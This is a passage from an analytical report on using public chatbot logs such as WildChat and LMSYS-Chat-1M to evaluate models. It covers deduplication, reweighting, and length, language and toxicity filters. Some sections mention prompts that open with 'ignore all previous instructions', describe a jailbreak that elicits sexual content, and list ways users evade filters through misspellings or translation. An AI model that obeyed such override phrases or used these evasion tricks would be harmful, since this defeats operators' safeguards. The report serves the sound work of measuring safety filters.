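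A match in one category doesn't rule out a mismatch in another. Ma and colleagues classed 40.9% of a sample of WildChat's British conversations as related to work, close to the global figure for ChatGPT. But fiction made up 40.2% of Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's British sample, while writing of all kinds makes up only 28.1% of ChatGPT use worldwide.

Claude's users differ from both groups. Entrepreneur's *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* reports that programming makes up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages and 33% of work-related Claude conversations. The first figure covers all messages and the second only work, so a fairer figure for ChatGPT is the 13.8% of its work conversations that Signals classes as technical help, a category that also includes mathematics and data analysis. Claude's share is still more than twice as high. WildChat may therefore have too much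 programming for someone evaluating a general chatbot and too little for someone evaluating a tool for developers.

### How use has changed

The conversations are also old. Even WildChat-4.8M stops in mid-2025, and people's use of chatbots has changed quickly. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the United Nations University's summary of OpenAI's study, reports that writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT use while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%.

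On Copilot, simple lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% in six months, and requests to write or edit something rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual users' habits barely changed during this time. The mix shifted because newcomers had different habits from earlier users. Following the same early users for longer would therefore have missed most of the change.

WildChat shared only some of these trends. The share of more complicated research requests rose from 12.7% to 19.2% on Copilot but fell from 22.7% to 11.3% in WildChat. An evaluator therefore can't assume that WildChat's later conversations changed in the same direction as chatbot use in general.

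Some apparent changes in WildChat may come from automated traffic. Ma and colleagues class some conversations as self-expression, a category that includes greetings, chat and role play. Its share of Australian conversations stayed mostly below 10% until late 2024 and reached 60% in June 2025. They suggest that people had begun to use the chatbot for more personal matters. But greetings and small talk averaged only 1.05 turns per conversation, and the automated "Zexy" chats from Blockman Go arrived in bursts after September 2024. If some of those chats came through Australian addresses, they could account for part of the rise.

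People also adapt their prompts to the model they are using. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 139,535 conversations from 7,955 WildChat users. Most people settled on a small set of phrasings within their first few conversations, and wording from those early attempts was 5 to 50 times as likely to recur. When users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to experiment again. Zhu and colleagues can't show that the new model caused this change, but the change suggests that someone who learned to prompt GPT-3.5 in 2023 would write differently to a current model.

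Newer models also influence what users say next more than older ones did. Karnam and colleagues collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, covering December 2022 to January 2026. The share of conversations in which users took up at least one of the chatbot's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, and it increased markedly after GPT-4o was released. In a conversation with GPT-3.5, the user's later messages respond to a model that steered people much less.

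The old conversations are also shorter. Karnam and colleagues accepted only donors with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so they compared them with 300 WildChat users who met the same conditions. The donors averaged 6.0 turns per conversation and the WildChat users 2.6. From first message to last, conversations lasted an average of 16.6 hours for the donors and 0.4 hours in WildChat. The design of WildChat's chat service probably explains part of the difference. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) notes that WildChat's users could not create accounts and that the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. A ChatGPT user can reopen a conversation the next day and continue it.

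Tools play a limited part in ordinary chat. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that people used web search, image generation and code execution in fewer than 16% of the donated conversations. However, the share of conversations in which the user delegated a task rose from below 20% in early 2023 to between 30% and 35% in late 2025. Agents mostly work in other products, so WildChat and ordinary ChatGPT histories contain little of their work.

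### Weighting the conversations

The weights that correct for oversampling risky conversations can also correct for an unusual mix of users. Each conversation's weight is its user group's share of real use divided by that group's share of the corpus.

Take the Indian conversations, with the donated histories as the standard. Suppose that a model makes mistakes in 10% of programming conversations and 2% of the others. On the WildChat sample, its error rate would be

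$$0.344 \times 10\% + 0.656 \times 2\% \approx 4.8\%$$

With weights, each programming conversation counts as 0.076/0.344, or about 0.22, and each of the others as 0.924/0.656, or about 1.41. The estimate becomes

$$0.076 \times 10\% + 0.924 \times 2\% \approx 2.6\%$$

The correction loses some precision, because a few heavily weighted conversations can dominate the result. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, $(\sum_i u_i)^2 / \sum_i u_i^2$, where $u_i$ is the weight of conversation $i$. Here, 1,000 weighted conversations give about the same precision as 760 unweighted ones, which most evaluators would accept. Travel is harder to correct for, because 1,000 WildChat conversations contain about six on travel, and each must count more than five times to match Copilot's occasional users. A single bad travel answer then moves the estimate by half a percentage point.

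Weighting also assumes that the recorded conversations in a group resemble the missing ones. A developer's request for help with a database and a beginner's first spreadsheet formula might both count as programming, but a model may handle one much better than the other. Smaller groups would help, but their true shares are unknown. WildChat records a user's country and language but not their age or occupation, so an evaluator can't weight by those two, though both affect how people use chatbots.

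Reweighting can't correct for a kind of conversation that is missing from the sample. WildChat, for example, has almost no requests for website navigation. Some people type "facebook" into Copilot to open Facebook, and such requests were 5.3% of Copilot's conversations at the start of the study. This gap may not matter much, but other missing uses matter more, such as long tasks with access to someone's files.

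If a share $m$ of real use is missing altogether, the overall failure rate is

$$r = (1-m)\,r_{\text{recorded}} + m\,r_{\text{missing}}$$

and the corpus contains no information about $r_{\text{missing}}$. Suppose that a model fails in 0.2% of the recorded kinds of conversation and that 5% of real use is missing. The true rate could then be anywhere from 0.19% to 5.19%. Recording another million conversations on the same website would barely narrow that range. This is probably why Sheahan and Carroll's predictions from WildChat were worst for the faults most relevant to agents.

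The problem seems smaller for more familiar tasks. Williams and colleagues' estimates were somewhat less accurate with WildChat than with recent production data. The difference is a rough measure of how much accuracy is lost by using the wrong people and years, at least for the faults and models they tested.

Donated histories could fill some of the gaps, but researchers can seldom publish them. Karnam and colleagues promised not to share their donors' conversations with anyone else and to delete them within three years of finishing the project. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella release summary tables and metadata. Outsiders can use such tables to choose weights, but they can't test a new model on the donated prompts without access to them.

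Some newer conversations are public. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) uses a release from compar:IA, a French public service where people compare two models' answers. The release contains 410,016 conversations up to May 2026, which helps with the age of the data. But compar:IA's visitors, like Chatbot Arena's, came to a website for comparing models, which most chatbot users never do.

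## Whether repeated conversations are noise or real demand

Hicke and Tomlinson found that about 39% of the conversations in WildChat-4.8M begin with the same 500 characters as at least 99 others, and that these conversations fall into 774 template families. An evaluator who samples the corpus at random will therefore draw many prompts that differ only in a name, a recipe or a pasted paragraph, and has to decide how much weight to give each family.

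The ten largest families make up almost 17% of the corpus:

| What the prompt asks for | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chat as "Zexy" in a Blockman Go group | 200,698 | 6.3% |
| Write prompts for the image generator Midjourney | 145,547 | 4.5% |
| Generate synthetic data that shows different styles of thinking | 44,020 | 1.4% |
| Write a text in Russian about a film or television series | 33,691 | 1.1% |
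| Decide whether a text is a job description | 24,949 | 0.8% |
| Write questions and answers in Vietnamese about a passage | 21,045 | 0.7% |
| Label names and concepts in financial text | 18,348 | 0.6% |
| Put recipe ingredients into a standard format | 17,099 | 0.5% |
| Translate recipes from English into French | 15,589 | 0.5% |
| Summarise a job description | 14,185 | 0.4% |

The other 764 families have about 930 conversations each on average.

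All of the top ten families except Midjourney arrived in intense bursts after September 2024. Potts and Sudhof, who call the Zexy conversations "Blockman", found them only between April and July 2025 and also estimate that there are more than 200,000. Several of the other families seem to come from software that calls the chatbot as one of its steps. Both job-description prompts begin with a command to ignore all previous instructions and then refer to a text below, so the same program probably sent both.

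People can produce a lot of repetition too. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) mention one prolific WildChat user who kept returning to the characters of the video game Doki Doki Literature Club, presumably for fan fiction. To remove this user's conversations, they deleted every conversation that mentioned Natsuki, Sayori, Monika or Yuri. That rule would also delete unrelated conversations containing one of those names, such as a question about Yuri Gagarin.

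### How researchers find copies

The simplest way to find repeats is exact matching, in which a program turns each text into a short code, called a hash, and looks for hashes that occur more than once. This is fast, but changing a single letter changes the hash. WildChat's hashes also cover whole conversations, so if two people type the same prompt and get differently worded replies, their conversations don't match.

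To find templates, researchers often look for shared n-grams, or sequences of n words, such as the 7-gram "I want you to act as a". *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), a paper on training models to imitate chatbot users, counted the 7-grams in WildChat's opening prompts and examined the most frequent patterns. One template appeared in 81,196 conversations. It was presumably the Midjourney one, because the other families in the table came later. Removing all near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations.

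Many people begin a prompt with "I want you to act as a" and then ask for quite different things, so a common seven-word opening doesn't prove that a prompt is a template. Gul and colleagues therefore dropped a conversation if its first seven words opened at least 50 conversations and its first 12 words also opened at least 15. A conversation that began "I want you to act as a travel guide for my trip" would probably be kept, because few others would begin with the same 12 words.

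Other researchers compare only the start of each prompt. Hicke and Tomlinson use the first 500 characters, or about 80 words, which two people are very unlikely to write identically and independently. They say this strict definition probably misses other automated traffic. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, compared only the first 100 characters. They were looking for odd model behavior on WildChat prompts and wanted variety, so they kept at most five prompts with the same opening.

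Embedding similarity can catch copies with different wording, such as "how many r's are in strawberry" and "count the letter r in strawberry". It takes more computation, since 3.2 million prompts form about 5 trillion pairs to compare, though there are faster approximate methods. It also requires choosing a similarity threshold. WildBench's is 0.9 and Arena has used 0.7. These thresholds may not be comparable, because different embedding models give different similarities for the same pair of texts.

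Researchers can also look for repetition within each user's history. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) cut each WildChat user's messages into overlapping 120-character pieces, starting a new piece every 60 characters. It treated a user as a script if the same piece appeared in at least eight of their messages, or in at least five if the repetition covered more than 40%. This removed 5,777 users and left 92,557. The method could wrongly flag a novelist who pastes the same character description into every request, and it could miss a program that puts a name of varying length before fixed text, because the pieces would no longer line up.

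A simpler option is to limit the number of conversations per user. Hicke and Tomlinson dropped every IP address that had more than 161 conversations or appeared in more than three countries, states or languages. This removed 3,099 addresses (0.17% of the total) and their 677,000 conversations (about 21% of the corpus). The late spikes remained. During those spikes, the number of different addresses also rose sharply, and fewer conversations came from returning users. A per-address limit does little against a program that sends its traffic through thousands of addresses.

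### What the filters leave

The effect of these methods is easiest to see in one complete filtering run. For *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, researchers wanted conversations from WildChat-4.8M that were in English and not already in WildChat-1M:

| Step | Removed | Share removed at this step | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the standard version | | | 3,199,860 |
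| Remove exact duplicates | 330,778 | 10% | 2,869,082 |
| Remove conversations also in WildChat-1M | 758,979 | 26% | 2,110,103 |
| Keep only English | 1,093,438 | 52% | 1,016,665 |
| Remove prompts with a common 7-gram | 768,835 | 76% | 247,830 |

The last step drops a conversation if its opening prompt contains any 7-gram that occurs more than 100 times in the corpus. Exact matching had removed only a tenth of the conversations, so most of the repetition is near-copies.

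The same rule removed 36% of the English conversations in WildChat-1M, reducing them from 474,405 to 301,396. The researchers take the much larger drop in the newer corpus as a sign of how common repeated queries are there. The late bursts of automated traffic must explain a good part of that larger drop, but the rule is also stricter on a larger corpus because the limit stays at 100. An ordinary phrase that occurs in one conversation in 8,000 would appear about 59 times among 474,405 conversations and about 127 times among 1,016,665, so the rule would remove those conversations only from the larger set.

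Long prompts are also more likely to fail, because a common 7-gram anywhere in the prompt is enough. A 1,000-word prompt contains 994 7-grams, while a 20-word prompt contains 14. If each 7-gram independently had a one in 1,000 chance of being common, the long prompt would fail about 63% of the time and the short one about 1.4%. The filter could easily remove a conversation in which someone pastes in a contract or a standard software licence. The 247,830 conversations that remain are therefore not a count of the genuine ones.

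Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) used a different, harsher filter in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*. They wanted to study how people talk to chatbots, so they tried to remove everything that scripts had sent to LMSYS-Chat-1M. The prompt "Write a single dot and wait for my prompt", for example, occurs almost 1,000 times. They removed prompts that appeared more than three times, as well as conversations whose opening prompts had the same first or last 25 characters. This cut the number of English conversations by 62%, from 777,000 to 295,000.

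LMSYS-Chat-1M had users at more than 200,000 IP addresses, and many of them could have typed "hello" once. Repeated prompts may therefore come from real users even if, as Schneider and colleagues reasoned, a person is unlikely to type the same prompt many times. The 25-character rule is harder to defend because it would count any two prompts that begin with "Write a short story about" (exactly 25 characters) as copies, even if one asked for a story about a dragon and the other for a story about a divorce. The 62% figure is probably well above the true share of automated traffic.

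Most of these filters come from projects that train models to imitate users or that study how people write, where text written by a program is clearly unwanted. Such text may still be acceptable in a test of chatbots, and the number of conversations a filter removes doesn't show whether it is.

### Repeated prompts on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena limited how often the most common 0.1% of prompts could count toward its rankings, according to *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the group that then ran the site. The limit applied to about 1,000 prompts, mostly greetings in various languages, because many first-time visitors just say hello. Each prompt could count at most 25 times, which removed about 8.6% of all votes.

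In a later study, *How Many User Prompts are New?*, Dunlap, Lu and colleagues (2025) analyzed 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024 and found that 2.1% of the prompts were some version of "hi". Greetings had apparently become less common, although the earlier 8.6% also included some other popular prompts. About 75% of each day's prompts were new, meaning that no prompt from an earlier day had an embedding similarity to them of 0.7 or more. That share settled between 70% and 80%, even as the pool of earlier prompts grew.

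Some of the repeats were test questions, such as how many r's are in "strawberry" or whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. People ask these when a new model comes out because most models used to get them wrong. In the week of August 8, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the share of new prompts fell sharply and many of the most common prompts were about strawberries. Fewer than 1% of all prompts matched a question in a popular published benchmark, so these tests mostly spread from person to person.

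Many other repeats came from people sending the same prompt again on the same day. Dunlap and colleagues also compared each prompt with everything submitted before it, including earlier that day. They give 65% in one place as the share already seen and in another as the share that was new, but only the second fits their other numbers. If 35 of every 100 prompts were repeats, and 60% of those repeated the same user's earlier prompt, removing them would leave 79 prompts, 65 of them new. That is 82%, close to the figure of about 80% they report.

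Dunlap and colleagues welcome these repeats. The site shows a different pair of models each time, so a second vote on the same question adds a new comparison. This benefit disappears in a benchmark built from the log, because every model answers every prompt and a second copy mostly doubles that prompt's weight.

It is harder to decide whether to keep stock questions, such as how many letters are in "strawberry". Real people typed them, and an evaluation meant to predict Arena's votes should probably include them, but there is less reason to include them when testing whether a model is useful at work. Developers can also easily train a model to answer well-known questions, so a high score on them may show only that the developer did so.

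### One program or thousands of requests

Whoever wrote the Zexy instructions made one decision about how to use a chatbot, but it appears 200,000 times in a random sample of WildChat-4.8M, which gives other people's requests less weight. The copies also provide much less information than 200,000 unrelated requests would, because a model that misreads the instructions will tend to fail on all of them.

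Let $n$ be the number of prompts from one family in a test, and $\rho$ the correlation between a model's results on any two of them. If the evaluator wants to know how well the model handles templates in general, the family is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent prompts. With 300 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. An evaluator who treats them as 300 independent results will report a confidence interval that is far too narrow. (This doesn't apply to someone who cares only about that one template, for whom the 300 prompts are a perfectly good sample.)

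The argument for keeping repeated conversations is that people really use chatbots this way. Potts and Sudhof say that the Midjourney and Blockman conversations "represent real usage patterns that AI services are likely to experience". One person may have set up Zexy, but several people seem to have chatted with it, and each would have noticed a bad answer. The Midjourney instructions spread because many people wanted to use them. Each person who pasted them in had a particular picture in mind, so deleting all of these conversations would remove a use of chatbots that was popular in 2023.

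How much a family should count therefore depends on whether the evaluator wants to represent conversations, people or programs. Weighting by conversations would give Zexy its full 6%, while weighting by programs would count it the same as any other program. Weighting by people would put it somewhere in between, but WildChat doesn't show how many people took part in the group chats.

Even an evaluator who wants to represent conversations has reason to keep many different templates with a small weight each, rather than let one or two dominate. Potts and Sudhof point out that both families were one-off events and that future ones may be different. Any busy service will probably receive automated traffic, but there is no reason to expect another gaming chatbot that makes up exactly 6% of it. WildChat's service may also have attracted far more automated traffic than an ordinary chat product would,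 because developers of such programs, who would normally pay for API access, could use its chat page for free.

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, and 300 of them come from one template family.

| | Score on the other 700 prompts | Score on the template | Score on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 95% | 70.5% |
| Model Y | 65% | 70% | 66.5% |

X leads by four points with the family in the test, and Y leads by five points without it. If $t$ is the family's share of the test, the two models tie when

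$$60 + 35t = 65 + 5t$$

which gives $t = 1/6$. X wins whenever the family makes up more than about 17% of the test. The person running the program should choose X and almost everyone else should choose Y, so one average score will mislead somebody. Publishing the two scores separately would avoid this, because readers could then apply whatever share fits their own use.

A low limit on the number of conversations per family has almost the same effect as removal. With Arena's limit of 25, the family would make up 3.4% of the test and Y would win by 65.2 to 61.2. X would win only with a limit above 140. If an evaluator applied Karvonen and colleagues' limit of five to the 774 families in WildChat-4.8M, 3,870 of the roughly 1.25 million templated conversations would remain, and their share of the collection would fall from 39% to about 0.2%. Researchers could still study a wide range of templates,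 but the templated conversations would hardly affect an average score. An evaluator who thinks that templated requests should make up a tenth of the test, for example, has to set that share directly.

### Results with and without the largest families

Potts and Sudhof's study of AI fluency, meaning how skilled people are at using chatbots, is a useful check on how much these families matter. They drew 1,000 English conversations for each month from May 2023 to July 2025 and ended up with 26,958 after losing a few. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each user's fluency as minimal, low, moderate or high, and also rated the complexity of the task from 1 to 5. The sample included 4,335 Midjourney and 1,654 Blockman conversations. Potts and Sudhof called the whole sample "Full" and the 20,969 conversations without these two families "Standard". (This is not the same as the standard version of WildChat-4.8M.)

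The sample included the same number of conversations from each month, so a burst could dominate the months it occurred in. Blockman made up about 41% of the sample from April to July 2025. The Midjourney template made up about a quarter of it from May 2023 to September 2024, then practically disappeared.

The two families had very different effects. Claude rated 98% of the Midjourney users as moderately fluent and gave 81% of their tasks a complexity of 3. The share of moderately fluent users seemed to decline over time in the full sample, but Potts and Sudhof found that the Midjourney conversations were driving the trend. The fluency label is doubtful here, because someone who pastes in long, careful instructions will look skilled even if someone else wrote them. The template also doesn't seem to have worked very well, since the image prompts it produced often didn't match what the user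 had asked for.

Blockman, a gaming chatbot, had the opposite effect. Claude gave 89% of Blockman tasks the lowest complexity rating and rated 64% of Blockman users as minimally fluent. In the full sample, the share of minimally fluent users rose sharply in the spring and summer of 2025, but the increase was smaller and less regular when Blockman was excluded. A company that relied on the full sample might have concluded that many beginners had arrived, when much of the change came from Blockman.

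Other results hardly depended on whether the two families were included. In every version of the data, the share of highly fluent users was very low, and those users tended to work with the chatbot step by step, while less fluent users mostly accepted what it gave them. The study's best-known result is that highly fluent users ran into problems more often (in 64% of conversations in the cleaned sample, compared with 24% for the least fluent), partly because they attempted harder tasks. After allowing for complexity and conversation length, however, greater fluency went with more success, and Potts and Sudhof found a similar relationship in the full sample.

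So the two families mainly distorted the estimates of how common each kind of user was and how that changed over time. They had less effect on the relationships between fluency and other variables. Similarly, Hicke and Tomlinson report that removing the templated conversations did not significantly change the trends they found in WildChat, though they had already left out the worst months. A ranking of models could be more sensitive to templated conversations, since one model may be unusually good at following a particular template.

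## What length, language and content checks remove and what they miss

Besides deduplication, most researchers apply a few simple rules about a prompt's length, its language, and whether it contains toxic or private material. Two measures show how well such a rule works. Precision is the share of the dropped prompts that were really bad, and recall is the share of all bad prompts that the rule drops. If $D$ is the set of dropped prompts and $B$ the set of bad ones, then

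$$\text{precision} = \frac{|D \cap B|}{|D|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|D \cap B|}{|B|}$$

Whether a prompt is bad depends on the test. A request for help stalking someone is useless for comparing models' writing, but a safety test needs requests like that.

### Length limits

Researchers set very different length limits. Zheng and colleagues dropped prompts with fewer than 32 characters or more than 1,536 before they sorted LMSYS-Chat-1M into topics. WildBench's limits are 10 and 3,000 tokens. For *Trust No Bot*, a study of the personal information in WildChat, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) dropped a conversation only if the user's messages totalled fewer than 20 characters. The table applies the two character-based rules to some examples.

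| Prompt | Characters | At least 20 | 32 to 1,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How is it going today?" | 22 | kept | dropped |
| "what is the meaning of life" | 27 | kept | dropped |
| "how many r's are in strawberry" | 30 | kept | dropped |
| "count the letter r in strawberry" | 32 | kept | kept |
| "can you explain gravity to a 10-year-old with a simple example" | 62 | kept | kept |
| A jailbreak from LMSYS-Chat-1M | about 1,200 | kept | kept |

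The first two are Zheng and colleagues' examples of bad test questions. The gravity question is one of their good ones, because the model has to explain a difficult idea simply and accurately. The 32-character minimum correctly removes the first two and keeps the gravity question, but it also keeps one wording of the strawberry question and removes another. The jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety rules, is longer and more specific than most ordinary requests, so no minimum length will catch it. It tells the model to begin with a warning that the content is educational, describes several characters, and asks for sexual scenes between them.

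Another conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M opens with "Write a single dot." At 19 characters, that message is too short for both minimums. The user went on to ask for an explicit story in several chapters, so a rule that checks only the opening message would remove a jailbreak because of its short opening, not its content. Mireshghallah and colleagues' rule would keep the conversation because it counts the total length of the user's messages.

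The upper limit of 1,536 characters probably reflects a software constraint more than a judgment about quality. Zheng and colleagues computed embeddings with a model that reads only the first 384 tokens of a text, which is 1,536 characters at four characters per token. This limit makes sense for sorting prompts into topics, but in a benchmark it would exclude a request to check a two-page letter. That request would fit within WildBench's limit of 3,000 tokens, or about 12,000 characters. The lower limit would also remove far more of WildChat than of LMSYS-Chat-1M, because WildChat's average user message is about four times as long.

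Some tests need short prompts. For EUDAIMONIA, Huang and colleagues considered opening messages of any length, and almost half of the real queries they kept are small talk. The safest minimum length is one character, which removes only empty messages. According to the description of *WildChat 4.8M Full*, some users submitted empty messages, and the chatbot sometimes responded to a request they hadn't made.

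No one seems to have published the precision or recall of these limits, though measuring them would take only an afternoon of reading. Suppose a limit drops 10% of the prompts, and someone reads 200 of the dropped prompts and 200 of the kept ones. If 160 of the dropped prompts they read are junk, precision is 80%, and the limit has removed junk equal to 8% of the original corpus. If 10 of the kept prompts they read are junk, or 5%, the junk that remains is 0.9 × 5%, or 4.5% of the original corpus. Recall is then 8/12.5, or 64%.

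### Language labels

An English-only rule removes more than half of the standard version of WildChat-4.8M, though most of what it removes isn't bad. A question about Russian tax law can test a model as well as one about American tax law, but the researchers may not be able to check the answer, or their software may work only in English, as it did for Mireshghallah and colleagues.

The rule also makes mistakes in both directions. When Huang and colleagues checked the last 368 candidates for EUDAIMONIA by hand, they found queries in other languages that WildChat had labelled as English and that had passed three language models screening for casual English conversation. They removed 46 queries, including some near-copies, so at most one candidate in eight had the wrong label. For *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) kept only English conversations from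 WildChat and from ShareLM, a collection of chats from several sources, and still found a few in other languages.

English prompts mislabelled as another language are harder to notice because the filter removes them before anyone reads them. Search queries give some idea of the problem, since many are as short as a typical chatbot prompt. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) ran FastText, a common language detector, on 1.4 million queries. Of the 55 that mentioned Bill de Blasio, the former mayor of New York, FastText labelled 24 as French, including "bill de blasio drops groundhog video", so an English-only filter would have removed them.

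FastText predicted English for more than 1.2 million of the queries, but only 875,000 of those predictions had a confidence of at least 0.5. A filter with that threshold would discard more than 300,000 queries that are probably in English.

Language detectors mislabel messages in languages they don't cover. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) studies chatbot users who mix English, Dutch, Spanish and Papiamentu/o, a Creole language of the southern Caribbean. The widely used detector langid.py doesn't include Papiamentu/o, so it labels Papiamentu/o messages as another language. A newer tool, GlotLID, covers more than 1,600 languages. The researchers instead had GPT-5.4-mini label the messages, which let them record when a single message contained several languages, and they corrected its mistakes by hand.

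Messages that mix languages are also common in ordinary chatbot use, because people paste in foreign text and ask for a translation or a summary. Yan and colleagues labelled each ShareChat message separately and combined the labels for the whole conversation. A message with one line of English above a long Japanese contract may well be labelled Japanese. A filter that keeps only English conversations therefore probably removes an unusually large share of translation requests.

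### Keyword lists and toxicity classifiers

The simplest content check looks for particular words. Huang, Choshen and colleagues kept conversations that contained at least one keyword for creative writing, science, business, education, mathematics or coding, such as "plot", "cell" or "exam". The question about gravity contains none of their keywords as a whole word, so a whole-word search would drop it. A search that also matches parts of words would keep it, but only because "example" begins with "exam".

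Toxicity filters usually rely on classifiers, models that give a text a score for qualities such as hatefulness or sexual content. Zhao and colleagues ran two of them, Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation tool, on WildChat's user messages:

| Flagged by | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| Detoxify | 8.12% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 6.05% |
| Both | 3.73% |
| At least one | 10.46% |

Detoxify and OpenAI's tool agree on only about a third of the messages that either one flags, so a researcher who removes what one flags will end up with a noticeably different collection from a researcher who uses the other.

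The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many toxic messages both tools missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works here. Let $T$ be the true share of toxic messages, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two tools' recall. If neither tool makes false alarms, the first flags $Tp_1$ of all messages and the second flags $Tp_2$. If they also make their mistakes independently, both flag $Tp_1p_2$. Multiplying the first two shares and dividing by the third gives

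$$T = \frac{Tp_1 \times Tp_2}{Tp_1p_2} \approx \frac{8.12\% \times 6.05\%}{3.73\%} \approx 13.2\%$$

By this estimate, Detoxify flags about 62% of toxic messages and OpenAI's tool flags 46%. The toxic messages that both tools miss make up 2.7% of all user messages, or about 70,000 in the original WildChat.

The tools probably aren't independent, because both will catch obvious obscenity and both may miss a coded insult. Suppose half of the toxic messages are obvious and half are subtle, and each tool catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each tool then catches 50% of all toxic messages, but the two overlap on 41% of them instead of the 25% that independence would give. The formula would return only 61% of the true share, so an estimate of 13.2% would mean that almost 22% of messages were toxic.

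Other errors would make the estimate too high. If a fifth of each tool's flags were false alarms and the two tools never made the same false alarm, the true share would be about 8.4%. The estimate would also be too high if the tools caught different things, such as insults and sexual content, because their flags would overlap less. The 13% is therefore a rough guess, although it's good evidence that neither tool finds everything.

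The results also depend on the threshold, so knowing that a dataset was filtered with Detoxify isn't enough to tell how strict the filter was. Zhao and colleagues counted a message as toxic if Detoxify scored it above 0.1, while Huang, Choshen and colleagues used 0.7, which lets much more through.

Filtering whole conversations also biases a collection against long ones. Zheng and colleagues count a conversation as unsafe if the moderation tool flags any message in it. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. A harmless conversation with one question and one reply then has a 2% chance of a false alarm, while one with 40 messages has a 33% chance ($1 - 0.99^{40}$). A filter that drops every flagged conversation would remove many of the long ones, which are already scarce in these collections.

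### Newer moderation models

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues chose 110 messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M that an earlier version of OpenAI's tool had not flagged, 25 of them harmless, and labelled them by hand. They then tested how well several models classified these messages, using F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and ranges from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.71, and a newer version of OpenAI's tool scored 0.36. Llama 2 7B scored 0 because it refused almost every request to classify a message. The test was deliberately hard for OpenAI's tool, since its earlier version had missed every toxic message in the set.

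Moderation models have improved since then, but real prompts remain difficult. The usual test is LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023), a random sample of messages from the Vicuna demonstration, the same service that supplied much of LMSYS-Chat-1M. Four researchers labelled it. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares models on ToxicChat and on other sets, including these two, with F1 as a percentage:

| Model | ToxicChat | Aegis | SimpleSafetyTests |
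|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.3 | 67.8 | 98.0 |
| WildGuard | 70.8 | 89.4 | 99.5 |
| OpenGuardrails-Text | 79.1 | 82.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 68.9 | 91.4 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 82.8 | 76.0 | 97.4 |

All five safety classifiers score almost perfectly on SimpleSafetyTests, but that set contains only harmful requests, so false alarms can't lower the score. Llama Guard 4 scores 98.0 there and 51.3 on real prompts. Qwen3Guard does better on ToxicChat with its loose setting and better on Aegis with its strict one, presumably because the people who labelled the two sets had different standards for what counts as harmful.

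*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) reports a best score of 78.8 on ToxicChat, achieved by GuardReasoner, a model that writes out its reasoning before deciding. GuardReasoner may have had an advantage because its training data included examples from ToxicChat. The paper's own model reasons internally and scores 75.3, but it is about 13 times as fast, which matters when checking millions of conversations.

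If 13% of messages are toxic, a filter with 80% precision and 80% recall (an F1 of 80%) correctly removes 10.4% of all messages and mistakenly removes another 2.6%. About 3% of the remaining messages are still toxic. The real figures may be worse, because LMSYS removed noisy and non-English messages and personal information from ToxicChat, and included only opening messages.

The strongest general-purpose models may now be better filters than specialized ones. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), which tests moderation of text together with other media, two of the top three models were not trained specifically for moderation. Judging a filter only by its recall can be misleading. On the same benchmark, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 80.3 for safety but only 34.5 for utility, because it flagged many harmless requests.

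### Safety tests and fiction

Removing toxic conversations makes sense for a test of general ability, but it removes material needed for safety tests. Zheng and colleagues kept unsafe conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M for this reason and built a small test from 50 jailbreak attempts. The lowest rates of flagged replies were 16% for Llama 2 13B and 18% for Claude 2. The rate was 34% for GPT-4 and 74% for Alpaca, an early open model.

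EUDAIMONIA may have lost relevant conversations before its own filtering began. Huang and colleagues developed its rules partly in response to court cases about young users who died by suicide or became involved in sexual relationships with chatbots. But they used the public version of WildChat-4.8M, which leaves out toxic conversations. These were identified partly with OpenAI's moderation tool, which has categories for self-harm and sexual content, so the conversations most like those court cases were probably missing.

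A newer collection, *sharetrawl*, deliberately includes toxic output. It contained 244,484 conversations from nine platforms in September 2026, and about 31% of its links came from ShareChat. But people chose to make these conversations public, and may have been reluctant to share their most disturbing ones.

Toxicity filters can also miss jailbreaks. Zheng and colleagues describe users who misspelled a forbidden word, replaced it with an invented name, or asked for a translation into another language and back. The user's messages may then look harmless even if the reply is harmful. Searching for the wording of a known template, such as the "Narotica" instructions in WildChat, finds exact copies but misses translated or rewritten versions.

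The share of flagged conversations differs greatly between models. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 23% of conversations with the 33-billion-parameter Vicuna contain a flagged user message, compared with 3% for the 13-billion-parameter version. Perhaps word got around that the larger model was easier to persuade, or perhaps a few persistent users preferred it. Either way, a toxicity filter would remove a much larger share of one model's users than of the other's. (Zheng and colleagues call all of these conversations jailbreak attempts, although their definition would also include a user who simply insulted the chatbot.)

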